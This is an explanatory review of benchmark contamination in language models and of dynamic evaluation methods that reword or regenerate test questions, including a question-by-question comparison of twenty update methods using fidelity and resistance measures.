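# Dynamic evaluation: reworking contaminated benchmarks to get clean scores for language models

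## Benchmark contamination and the idea of reworking old questions

Dynamic evaluation methods test language models on questions that change from one test to the next. Researchers turned to them because the standard tests are public and fixed, and language models train on much of the public internet, including those tests. A model that trained on a test can score well by recalling the answers. Researchers use these methods to try to get a fair score, often by making new questions out of the old ones.

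A benchmark is a test made up of questions, or items, each with a reference answer that the makers consider correct. A program or a human grader compares the model's responses with the reference answers, and the model's accuracy is the share of items it gets right. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. HumanEval asks for short computer programs and uses automatic tests to check whether they are right. People care about accuracy on a benchmark because they treat it as an estimate of a broader ability, such as how well a model does arithmetic in general. It is no longer a sound estimate if the model has already seen the questions.

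### How test questions reach training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers, in any form, in a model's training data. *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, a survey by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), separates exact copies from "syntactic" ones, where the test question appears with different punctuation, synonyms or phrasing. Whether syntactic copies should count as contamination is debated, since recall and reasoning are hard to tell apart in those cases, but the survey counts them.

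*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways that benchmark questions get into training data, most of them mundane. Developers who scrape the web pick up a benchmark's published files, and they also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its questions. Datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, may contain similar questions and answers. Some practitioners also add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add distillation, in which one model trains on the output of another and can pick up what the first one memorised. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark validity, considers contamination likely even when developers behave well.

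*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents unusually direct evidence of contamination. The study gave four base models (models that have had only the first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test. The study counted an item as leaked only if the complete question and its reference answer appeared together. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K, and in one HumanEval problem it reproduced a typo from the original. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% and 0.8%, respectively.

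### Why filters and detection tests do not settle the matter

The obvious precaution is an overlap filter. Before training, the developer searches the data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the benchmark, and deletes the matches. The filter misses paraphrases and translations. Only people with access to the training data can run it or check that it worked, and nearly everyone lacks that access because many developers keep their data private.

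Outsiders have to infer exposure from a model's behaviour, for instance from unusually high confidence in the exact wording of a test question. These inferences are often unreliable. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models and got the correct verdict in 201 of 335 cases. One method raises false alarms unless it has a comparison set that closely resembles the benchmark and that the model has certainly not seen. Another needs more text than a benchmark contains. The third gave similar scores to the training and test portions of the same dataset, so it could not show which the model had seen. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared methods that need only a model's output, and all scored about 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier review of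 50 papers, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), also found that some approaches performed close to random guessing on pre-training data.

A negative result is especially hard to read. It can mean a clean benchmark or a weak test, as Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) stress in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* They give a rough formula for the smallest leaked fraction of a benchmark that a test will catch four times out of five, at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

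smallest detectable fraction ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

Here m is the number of questions, and e is the gap between the test's average score on seen and on unseen items, in standard deviations. Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions and a test with e = 0.2. The formula gives 39%. If a fifth of the questions had leaked, the same approximation implies that the test would miss it about two times in three. (The formula itself proved unreliable for small samples, so these are orders of magnitude.)

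### The score that nobody can observe

Even a perfect detector could not show whether a model would have solved a question without having seen it. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) argues in causal terms that what matters for interpreting a score is how much exposure changed it.

Dynamic evaluation therefore aims to estimate the clean score, the accuracy the same model would have had if it had never been trained on the questions. A developer could observe this counterfactual only by training the model again on the same data with every form of the benchmark removed, and no such second copy exists for a finished model.

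Two versions of a model, clean and contaminated, can each be tested on two versions of a benchmark, the original and the reworked one. A clean model has not trained on the benchmark, and a contaminated model is the same model after such training. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three of the four combinations as its basic scenarios. The fourth is in the upper right cell of the table.

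| | Original benchmark | Updated benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | The clean score, which is the target | Shows whether the update made the questions harder or easier |
| Contaminated model | The inflated score | The score that dynamic evaluation offers as a substitute |

When a model is already trained and contaminated, only the bottom row can be measured. Accuracy often falls from left to right along that row, but memorisation may not explain the whole fall, because the new questions may also be harder. The familiarity drop is the part of the fall caused by the model having seen the old questions. Separating it from the effect of added difficulty requires evidence from the top row.

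One shortcut is to recompute each score with every leaked item marked wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* does. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks then falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last of the four models. This penalty is useful, but it does not give the clean score. It lowers ERNIE's HumanEval result from 100 to 3.66, which assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked problem by itself. Correct answers to leaked items that the probe missed also still count in full.

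Singh measured the effect of exposure directly, in an artificial setting. The experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary private fact that could not be worked out by reasoning. For each of two models and two programming languages, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of added weights). Each adapter learned the facts for one half of the tasks and served as the unexposed control for the other half. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points over the controls, which scored at the chance level of 25%.

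The size of the effect depended on the combination of model and language, so one cannot correct a contaminated score by subtracting a standard amount. A bigger problem for dynamic evaluation is that the advantage barely shrank when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points), and some of it remained after a deeper restructuring (2.8 to 5.6 points). Unlike these tasks, real benchmark questions can also be worked out by a model, so the sizes do not carry over, though the finding that paraphrasing removes little of the advantage might.

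### Why rework an old benchmark at all

Contaminated questions could be replaced with new ones, but the main obstacle is money. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice science questions written by domain experts, cost over $120,000, or roughly $270 a question. According to a post by one of its makers on an NYU website, that figure excludes the maker's own salary, experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, and each question took about two hours of expert time to write and check. Experts were also hard to find, since the best qualified already have good jobs. Even so, according to the post, expert agreement on the full, unfiltered collection was only 74%, so a fair number of the reference answers could be wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a later test of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, had a prize pool of $500,000, according to Epoch AI. A new public benchmark starts to leak as soon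 as it appears, so new questions would have to be paid for repeatedly.

Old benchmarks also have strengths worth keeping. Sun and colleagues regard MMLU and GSM8K as high-quality samples of the questions that come up in the fields these benchmarks cover, and years of published scores are available for comparison.

Reworking competes with other responses to contamination:

- Makers can keep the test set private behind a public leaderboard, as the translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) does, although Al-Lawati and colleagues object that this makes independent verification harder.
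- Live benchmarks such as LiveBench keep adding questions from recent sources, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent publication date does not by itself make a test set clean.
- Wholly synthetic tasks come from a program, as in DyVal, which draws a random graph, describes it in words and asks for the value at its root.

### The families of method

An original question from which new ones are made is a seed, and each new question is a variant. An update method is any procedure that turns the old benchmark into a reworked one. Here is an invented seed under three kinds of update:

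| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left? | 15 |
| Reworded | Each of a baker's 4 trays holds 6 rolls. Customers buy 9 rolls. How many does the baker still have? | 15 |
| Values resampled | A florist fills 7 vases with 8 tulips each and sells 12 tulips. How many tulips are left? | 44 |
| Task changed | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many more full trays must the baker bake to have at least 40 rolls? | 5 |

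Rewording is a meaning-preserving update, so the answer stays the same. It takes little work, and a language model can do it. But a model that memorised the answer "15" still gets the question right if it recognises the bakery problem in its new wording.

Resampling starts from a template, a version of the question with slots for names and numbers, and fills the slots with new values, so the memorised answer is now wrong. A memorised method (multiply, then subtract) still works, and it is debatable whether using one counts as cheating. Changing the task makes the memorised method fail too, but it can also make the question harder. The last question in the table takes an extra step, so even an uncontaminated model would get it wrong more often. Resampling and changing the task are both meaning-changing updates, because they ask something new.

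Two other families of methods leave the seed questions unchanged. In one, people write new questions that match the originals in style and difficulty, then compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. In the other, the evaluator uses the original questions but changes how the model's answers are sampled, hoping to get past the memorised response to what the model would otherwise have produced.

Al-Lawati and colleagues are sceptical of rephrasing, which in their view tends to degrade a benchmark's usefulness and difficulty.

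### Six criteria for a dynamic benchmark

Chen and colleagues noticed that researchers had proposed many dynamic benchmarks but had no agreed way to judge them. They proposed six criteria and rated whether each of 22 dynamic benchmarks supports each criterion fully, partially or not at all. The sample includes live and wholly synthetic benchmarks as well as reworked ones.

| Criterion | Definition | Benchmarks with no support (of 22) |
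|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Average agreement between the reference answers and the true answers, as an expert or other oracle would give them | 1 |
| Scalability | Questions produced per original question and per unit of cost | 2 |
| Collision | Average share of questions that two independently made versions have in common; also, how many versions it takes to regenerate all of an existing one | 8 |
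| Stability of complexity | Variance of a complexity measure from version to version | 6 |
| Diversity | Average difference between the versions and the seed set (external) and between one version and another (internal) | 7 |
| Interpretability | Whether people can follow how the procedure made each question (no formula) | 7 |

Seventeen of the 22 dynamic benchmarks have no support on at least one criterion, and Chen and colleagues conclude that existing dynamic benchmarks do not fully satisfy the criteria. All seven benchmarks that use a language model to generate questions lack interpretability, which matters because nobody can check thousands of generated questions by hand. Four of the five live benchmarks have no support on collision, stability or diversity. Benchmarks that follow fixed rules do best, with four of seven avoiding any "no support" mark.

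Benchmarks with only partial support for correctness are not counted as failures, so the correctness column can look better than it should. In LatestEval, which uses a language model to write reading-comprehension questions about recent texts, human annotators found that about 10% of the samples were unfaithful to the text or unanswerable.

Two of the definitions are also weaker than they look. Collision counts only identical questions. If the bakery template allows 240 combinations of numbers, a model could train on 239 of them and be tested on the last one with no collision, despite having seen nearly identical questions. Stability compares the versions with each other and not with the seeds, so a method that made every version equally harder than the original would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues want the criterion to help users tell contamination from added difficulty, which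 requires comparing the versions with the seeds. They concede that complexity is hard to measure and that existing measures rarely carry over from one field to another.

None of the six criteria measures whether a reworked score is close to the clean score. Measuring that requires a model in both its clean and its contaminated state. Sun and colleagues use both states to measure fidelity (whether a clean model gets the same questions right before and after the update) and contamination resistance (whether a model's results on the updated questions stay the same after it is trained on the originals).

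## Rewriting questions with a language model: Clean-Eval and its successors

Rewording thousands of test questions by hand is slow, so several early update methods gave the job to a language model. Clean-Eval only rewords the questions. Inference-time decontamination rewords only those that the tested model seems to have memorised. Meta Probing Agents also adds extra context and a wrong option. Two other methods, mimicking and extending, write new questions. These methods and most of the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores below are historical.

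In a later comparison, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o apply each method to the same question from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The original question's four options are that the Sun influences the formation of waves (the correct answer), creates water particles, makes organisms come to the surface, or provides minerals.

| Method | Question | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
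| Seed | "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?" | Four | It influences waves (A) |
| Clean-Eval | Asks for "the most accurate description of how the Sun influences the ocean" | Unchanged | Same (A) |
| Inference-time decontamination | "What is the primary influence of the Sun on oceanic conditions?" | Reworded; "minerals" becomes "nutrients" | Same (A) |
| Meta Probing Agents | Two sentences about the Sun and life on Earth, then "how does the Sun influence the behavior and characteristics of ocean waters?" | Reworded and shuffled, plus a fifth about salinity | Same, but now B |
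| Mimicking | "Which statement best describes the role of the Moon on ocean tides?" | New | The Moon's gravity influences tides |
| Extending: recall | Asks exactly how the Sun drives ocean circulation | New | Uneven heating creates winds, which drive currents |
| Extending: application | Asks how to model the effect of sunlight on currents | New | Heating changes the water's density, which drives circulation |
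| Extending: analysis | Asks how currents and temperature gradients together affect climate | New | Gradients drive currents, which redistribute heat |

The exact wording depends on the model that does the rewriting, and the original papers used older models than GPT-4o.

### Clean-Eval

*Clean-Eval* (2023) describes a procedure of four steps. An OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 carries out the first three.

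1. The model paraphrases the question in three ways.
2. It translates the text into other languages and back, which swaps some words for synonyms.
3. It compares each candidate with the original and discards those that it judges not to be equivalent. If nothing passes, the original question stays.
4. BLEURT, a separate model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, rates the surviving candidates against the original. The method keeps the one with the lowest score, the least similar.

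In multiple-choice tests the procedure rewrites only the question, which is why the options in the table are unchanged.

To test the method, the researchers contaminated a model on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on test questions for about 40 passes, using samples of roughly 300 items per benchmark. They did not report that model's accuracy before training. Their baseline was a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on different questions from the same dataset. Accuracy, in percent, on four of the tasks:

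| Task | Model trained on other questions | Model trained on the test questions | Same contaminated model, cleaned questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?) | 72.0 | 99.7 | 73.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 74.3 | 100.0 | 78.7 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 80.5 | 99.3 | 67.9 |
| AG News (sorting news articles by topic) | 31.7 | 54.0 | 51.3 |

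On MNLI and PIQA, the cleaned score is close to the baseline. On AG News, nearly all of the inflation remains. On RTE, the cleaned score is almost 13 points below the baseline, probably because rewriting made the questions harder or changed their answers. A loose synonym in either sentence can mean that the first no longer entails the second.

Another experiment in the paper shows how easily bad rewrites can be mistaken for successful cleaning. On SST2, where the task is to label film-review sentences as positive or negative, text-davinci-003 got 78% of the cleaned items right. When the equivalence check in step 3 was left out, it got 56%, not far above guessing. Human reviewers judged 97% of the SST2 items from the full procedure equivalent to the originals, but the paper reports no human review of RTE.

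The researchers did not train text-davinci-003, so they imitated contamination by putting the test question and its answer into the prompt as a worked example. On GSM8K, the model scored 12.3% with an unrelated example, 64.3% with the test question itself as the example, and 50.7% when the example was the original question and the test used a reworded version. The paper suggests that the unrelated-example score was low because the model did not write out its reasoning. The model could also have copied the answer to the reworded question from the prompt, because rewording does not change the answer. On MMLU, by contrast, the three scores were 59.0%, 73.7% and 57.0%.

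### Inference-time decontamination

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, wanted to leave a question alone unless the tested model had probably seen it. (The more recent *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses the same name for a different approach, which corrects the model's behaviour and leaves the questions alone.)

Their detector looks at the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the question. It takes the K least likely tokens and averages their probabilities:

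score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

A model tends to assign high probability to text it trained on, so a high score suggests that it has seen the question. If the score exceeds a threshold, GPT-4 rewrites the question and the detector checks the new version, for up to three rounds.

The prompt for arithmetic problems allows a new scene but no new numbers or steps, so that difficulty stays constant. For example, a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white becomes one about a pizza recipe with 2 cups of flour and half as much water. For MMLU, the method only substitutes synonyms, because any new background would need fact-checking.

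The experiment has a better control than Clean-Eval's. The researchers split the test questions into two halves on which Llama 2 7B was equally accurate, then trained the model on one half. Accuracy on the unseen half estimates how well the trained model does without memorised answers, and it includes any general skill the model gained from training.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MMLU (sample) |
|---|---|---|
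| Before training | 12.6 | 45.7 |
| After training, unseen half | 18.6 | 53.6 |
| After training, seen half | 40.1 | 87.5 |
| Seen half, flagged questions rewritten | 30.9 | 70.9 |
| Seen half, all questions rewritten | 28.8 | 61.3 |

The paper's headline reductions of 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU are relative, from 40.1 to 30.9 and from 87.5 to 70.9. The method removed 43% of the excess over the score on the unseen half for GSM8K and 49% for MMLU. Part of the excess remained because the detector missed 37% of the leaked GSM8K questions and 21% of the leaked MMLU ones. But even rewriting every question removed only 53% of the excess on GSM8K and 77% on MMLU.

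Zhu and colleagues also tested the model as it was before training. Its accuracy was 12.6% on the original GSM8K questions and 13.3% on the rewritten ones, and 45.7% and 44.0% on MMLU. This suggests that the rewrites were about as hard as the originals on average. Results from a clean model like this are needed to separate the effect of lost familiarity from that of added difficulty.

Averages can hide broken questions, though, and one of the paper's sample rewrites is broken. In the original, a farmer gives each of 20 chickens three cups of feed a day. The flock gets 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, which leaves 60 − 15 − 25 = 20 for the last meal. In the first rewrite, Carla prepares 3 litres of food a day for her butterflies, which then eat 15 litres in the morning. The word "each" is gone, so the problem no longer makes sense. Flaws like this favour a contaminated model,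 because it can recognise the numbers and still answer 20, while a model that works from the text may well not. Human reviewers found that the answer had changed in 3.9% of the GSM8K samples.

The team then applied the method to two models whose training data they did not know. On GSM8K, Microsoft's Phi-3 mini fell from 79.8% to 75.6% and Mistral 7B from 41.7% to 41.4%. These falls are hard to interpret without a clean version of either model. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because the detector flags different questions for different models and two models can therefore be given different tests.

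### Meta Probing Agents

*Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two "agents", meaning language models with assigned roles. A probing agent changes the question, and a judge agent compares the result with the original and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the probing agent tries again. GPT-4-Turbo played both roles.

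The method makes up to five changes, which the researchers link to three abilities from the psychology of testing:

- Language understanding: reword the question, reword the options, and shuffle the options.
- Problem solving: add context that is relevant to the topic but no help in answering.
- Domain knowledge: add a plausible wrong option.

Shuffling the options keeps a model from scoring well by memorising only the letter of the right answer. Adding an option carries a risk, because the new option has to be tempting but wrong. In the example about the Sun, the new option is that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity. This is arguably true, because sunlight evaporates seawater, which raises its salinity.

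All six models lost accuracy on all four benchmarks, by between 0.3 and 15.5 points. GPT-4-Turbo had the largest drop, from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU. Its accuracy also fell from 96.2% to 84.7% on ARC-Challenge and from 95.2% to 88.5% on GSM8K. GSM8K has no answer options, so only rewording and added context apply there. Zhu and colleagues took the drops as a sign of possible contamination.

That inference is weak because some of the changes are meant to make the questions harder. On MMLU, adding context alone lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by 2.9 points, and adding a fifth option alone lowered it by 3.0. The language changes together lowered it by 9.2. A clean model might have lost as much, but the experiments did not test both a clean and a deliberately contaminated version of any model.

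The nearest thing to a control was a set of 30 new reasoning questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored 60% on them both before and after the changes. This is some evidence that the changes do little harm on unfamiliar questions, but the set is so small that a fall as large as the one on GSM8K would have amounted to two questions. The result also doesn't show what happens on knowledge questions like MMLU's, where GPT-4-Turbo's fall was largest.

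Thirty human reviewers checked 1,800 reworked questions and judged that 94% were equivalent to the originals and that 97% of the answers were still correct. The reviewers checked separate samples for the three groups of changes, so questions that have gone through all five changes may be faulty more often. The quality also depended heavily on GPT-4-Turbo. When the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemini Pro as the judge, questions with altered meanings passed the check.

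### Mimicking and extending

Ying, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Dataset Updates Towards Reliable and Timely Evaluation of Large Language Models*, generated new questions instead of preserving the originals. Their mimicking method shows a model a seed question, and optionally a description of the task, and asks for a different question in the same style. Their extending method first reduces the seed to a concept or a name, then asks for questions about it at several levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to rank learning goals. The levels are recall and understanding, application, analysis, and evaluation.

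The old reference answer no longer fits, so the generating model has to supply a new one, which may be wrong. For extended questions, the researchers told the model to return "None" if it could not answer its own question confidently. They filtered the mimicked questions with programs or with the model's own checks. Five human reviewers then gave full marks to 86.7% of the answers in a sample of 120 mimicked questions and 92.7% in a sample of 60 extended ones.

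To simulate leakage, the team fine-tuned four small models on test questions from ten tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. The results for Llama 2 7B on four tasks show where mimicking works and where it does not (accuracy in percent, before and after training on the originals):

| Task | Original questions | Mimicked questions |
|---|---|---|
| International law | 57.8 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 70.8 |
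| Econometrics | 28.1 → 65.8 | 32.7 → 34.6 |
| Abstract algebra | 14.0 → 52.0 | 17.2 → 31.2 |
| Computer science algorithms | 2.0 → 42.2 | 2.6 → 34.0 |

Training on the leaked questions barely helped with the new ones in law and econometrics, but it helped a lot in algebra and algorithms. Ying and colleagues suspect that the models had learned which answers are common in the algorithms task, where the answers are numbers from 1 to 10. That knowledge would carry over to any new question in the same format.

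A score that leakage does not inflate can still be a poor substitute for the original one. The untrained model scored 12 points higher on the mimicked law questions than on the real ones. On a task about chemical elements, GPT-4's score instead fell from 79.9% to 15.7%. The original questions in that task asked, for instance, which element has one more proton than hydrogen, while the mimicked ones asked about two more protons, which takes an extra step. On the other nine tasks, scores were fairly consistent across four rounds of mimicking, with a standard deviation of about 3 points or less.

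For the two tasks where mimicking failed, Ying and colleagues used extending instead. GPT-4 graded the models' free-form answers, and only full marks counted. Llama 3 8B scored 34.6% on the extended algebra questions before it was trained on the leaked originals and 12.1% afterwards. Mistral 7B fell from 21.8% to 0.9%. The researchers count this as a success because leakage no longer inflates scores. But the contaminated models now score far below their results before contamination, which is also an error. Fine-tuning on short answers may have damaged their ability to write long ones.

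### A fall in accuracy, or a return to the clean level

Sun and colleagues distinguish two standards of success in this literature. One is "accuracy drop", under which an update works if a contaminated model does worse on the new questions than on the old. Their example is Meta Probing Agents. Almost any change that makes questions harder or invalid meets this standard.

Under "accuracy matching", the contaminated model's score on the new questions should return to the clean level. They put the other three papers in this group, although the Clean-Eval paper also marks every fall from the contaminated score with an arrow, including the one on RTE that ended 13 points below the baseline. Matching is a better standard, but it requires a clean model for comparison. The Clean-Eval paper labels its baseline only "possibly" uncontaminated. In the inference-time decontamination study, the detector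 flagged almost 30% of the MMLU questions that the researchers had held back from training, which they took as a hint that Llama 2 had already been trained on some of them.

Matching average scores can also mislead. Suppose a clean model gets only the first and second questions of a test right, and after contamination it gets only the fourth and fifth right on the updated version. The scores are identical, but the updated test may be measuring something else. Sun and colleagues therefore retested all of these methods question by question, on models they had first screened for contamination.

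## A controlled test of twenty update methods

Sun and colleagues took ten models that appeared to be clean and trained separate copies of each on five benchmarks. They then compared the clean and contaminated copies on 20 updated versions of the questions. Light edits left most of the effects of contamination in place. The updates that removed most of those effects also changed which questions the clean models got right.

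### Scoring an update question by question

Sun and colleagues record a model's results as a list with one entry per question, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. R(M, D) is the list for model M on benchmark D. D^S is the benchmark after update method S, and M^D is the model after training on D. H is the share of questions on which two lists differ, known as the normalised Hamming distance. The two measures are:

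fidelity = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, D^S))

resistance = 1 − H(R(M, D^S), R(M^D, D^S))

An update method needs to do well on both fidelity and resistance. A benchmark with no update has a fidelity of exactly 1, but its resistance may be poor. Replacing an arithmetic test with a history test might give high resistance, but the new test would no longer measure arithmetic.

Here is an invented test of five questions:

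| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original questions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Clean model, updated questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, updated questions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 40% |

The update restored the average score exactly to its clean value, but the first two rows agree only on Q3, so fidelity is 1/5, or 0.2. The last two rows agree on Q1, Q2 and Q4, so resistance is 3/5, or 0.6.

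### Choosing the models and contaminating them

The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, and 1,000-question samples of MMLU and RepliQA. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common human misconceptions. RepliQA's questions are about fictional people and places in invented documents.

The researchers started with 14 models and used three tests to exclude any that had been trained on the questions. The first test checks whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the least likely words of a question. The second compares the probability the model assigns to the benchmark in its published order and in shuffled orders. In the third, the model has to guess the text of a hidden wrong answer option. Four models failed at least one test. The other ten have between 3 and 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

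The ten models may not all have been clean. Qwen2.5-3B failed the guessing test on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions stayed in the study, even though models from one family usually share much of their training data. Phi-3-medium passed the order test on MMLU with a p-value of 0.050, and any lower value would have counted as contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which searched training corpora for benchmark text, flagged 27.7% of MMLU entries and 32.6% of ARC-Challenge entries as contaminated in one large web corpus.

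If a "clean" model had already seen part of a benchmark, more training on it would change fewer results, so resistance would look too high. Rewording the benchmark could also make it less familiar to the model, so fidelity would look too low. This is less of a concern for GSM8K, which was very clean in the same corpus. It does not apply to RepliQA, which came out in December 2024 and is about things that do not exist.

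Sun and colleagues then contaminated the models in two ways:

- **Mild:** they mixed three copies of the benchmark with 20,000 general instruction-following samples and trained the model on the mixture once.
- **Intensive:** they trained the model on the benchmark alone, three times over.

The model is therefore trained on each question three times under both recipes, which differ mainly in how much other material they include. Accuracy rose in every case. On GSM8K, the gain ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Falcon3-10B under mild contamination to 54.7 for Vicuna-7B under intensive contamination.

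GPT-4o produced all the updates. Sixteen of the 20 methods preserve meaning. Eleven of these make a single kind of edit, such as adding typos, replacing words with synonyms, translating the question or shuffling the options. The other five, which include Clean-Eval, inference-time decontamination and Meta Probing Agents, combine several edits. The four methods that change meaning are mimicking and three kinds of extending.

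The combined methods differ somewhat from the published ones. For example, the edits listed for inference-time decontamination include added context and paraphrased options even for MMLU, where the original method used only synonyms.

### Results

The table gives averages over the ten models on MMLU.

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
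| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Typos | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.854 |
| Clean-Eval | 0.881 | 0.886 | 0.861 |
| Inference-time decontamination | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.877 |
| Meta Probing Agents | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Mimicking | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| Extending: application | 0.658 | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Extending: analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |
| Extending: recall | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

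Resistance is easier to read as the share of results that contamination changed. With no update, mild contamination changed 11.8% of the results on MMLU. With Clean-Eval it changed 11.4%, with Meta Probing Agents 9.9%, and with the recall extension 2.9%. (The paper's prose names recall and application as the extensions that reach about 0.97, but according to its own table they are recall and analysis.)

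Meta Probing Agents is supposed to preserve the meaning of questions, but its fidelity on MMLU is about as low as that of the methods that write new questions, and it is much less resistant to contamination than they are.

For each benchmark, the researchers tested whether an update raised resistance significantly above the level with no update. No meaning-preserving method did so on all five benchmarks. Inference-time decontamination and Meta Probing Agents came closest, with significant gains on some of them. All four meaning-changing methods significantly raised resistance on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the only benchmarks the researchers tried them on, but their fidelity was low.

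The preprint said that no existing method significantly improved resistance on every benchmark. The conference version limits that statement to meaning-preserving methods but keeps the broader conclusion that no method effectively balances fidelity and resistance.

A gain on all five benchmarks is a demanding standard, and GSM8K made it especially hard to meet. Under mild contamination, resistance on GSM8K was 0.748 with no update and between 0.739 and 0.768 with each applicable method.

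On RepliQA, translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 under mild contamination and from 0.597 to 0.959 under intensive contamination. Translating them into French raised it to 0.954 and 0.948. The models had learned invented facts in English and apparently could not retrieve most of them when asked in another language. Chinese translation made no such difference on MMLU (0.880) or GSM8K (0.744), where a model can often work out the answer or has already learned it.

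### Faulty rewrites

An update can change a question so much that the reference answer no longer fits. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the original TruthfulQA question is "At what age can you vote?", and the correct answer is that it depends on the country. Meta Probing Agents added background about democracy in the United States and changed the question to the minimum voting age there. The reference answer stayed the same, so a model that correctly answers 18 is marked wrong.

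A question from ARC-Challenge asks for the products of the reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The analysis extension turned it into a question about how the products of this neutralisation reaction compare with those of others. The new version requires knowledge of a whole class of reactions instead of just one, so a clean model could reasonably get a different result.

The recall extension also produced a wrong answer key. GPT-4o turned an MMLU item about whether two everyday actions are morally wrong into a question asking for the philosophical definition of "moral wrong" in contemporary ethics. It marked the option about breaking a universal law as correct, but a human expert chose the one about fairness and justice. The question itself is doubtful, since philosophers don't agree on a definition.

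Low fidelity can reveal such problems, but it does not prove that the new questions are bad, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that when fidelity is low, people must check the questions' difficulty, subject and answers, so the update is no longer fully automatic.

This is a fair point about cost, but fidelity is a harsh measure of new questions. The paper's figures for accuracy gains, changed results and retained correct answers imply that the clean models averaged about 67% on MMLU. If MMLU were replaced with unrelated questions of exactly the same difficulty, that average would stay the same, but the two sets of results would agree by chance on only about 56% of questions (0.67² + 0.33²). Fidelity would then be 0.56, even though the new questions would work just as well for an evaluator who only wants the average.

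### Questions that every model fails or passes

Resistance is high whenever results stay the same. If an update made every question impossible, the clean and contaminated models would both fail everything, and resistance would be a perfect 1. Fidelity guards against this because it falls when the clean model fails questions it used to get right. On MMLU, such an update would have a fidelity of only about 0.33.

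The safeguard does not work on RepliQA. The same kind of calculation implies that the clean models got only about 1% to 5% of the questions right, as expected when the answers are in documents they have never seen. An update that turned every question into gibberish would therefore get a fidelity of 0.95 to 0.99 and a resistance of 1. Chinese translation has a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.966, but we cannot tell from these scores whether the translated questions are good.

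*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a measure used to evaluate methods that keep the questions and change how the model answers. When the measure weighted every question equally, a hypothetical method that made a weak model fail every question scored better than leaving the contaminated model alone. The paper therefore groups questions by how often the clean model solves them and weights each group equally.

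Questions that are too easy cause the same problem, and this may have raised the recall extension's scores. Suppose that models got 95% of its MMLU questions right, regardless of how they did on the seeds. The expected fidelity would be 0.67 × 0.95 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 0.65, close to the reported 0.655. Resistance would also be high, because contamination can add little to a score of 95%. Other explanations also fit the numbers. The clean models' accuracy on the updated questions would help to decide between them, but the paper's tables do not include it.

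### Changes that have nothing to do with memory

Language models often sample their answers, which means that they pick each word partly at random. A model may then solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. If its solve probability is 0.7, two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

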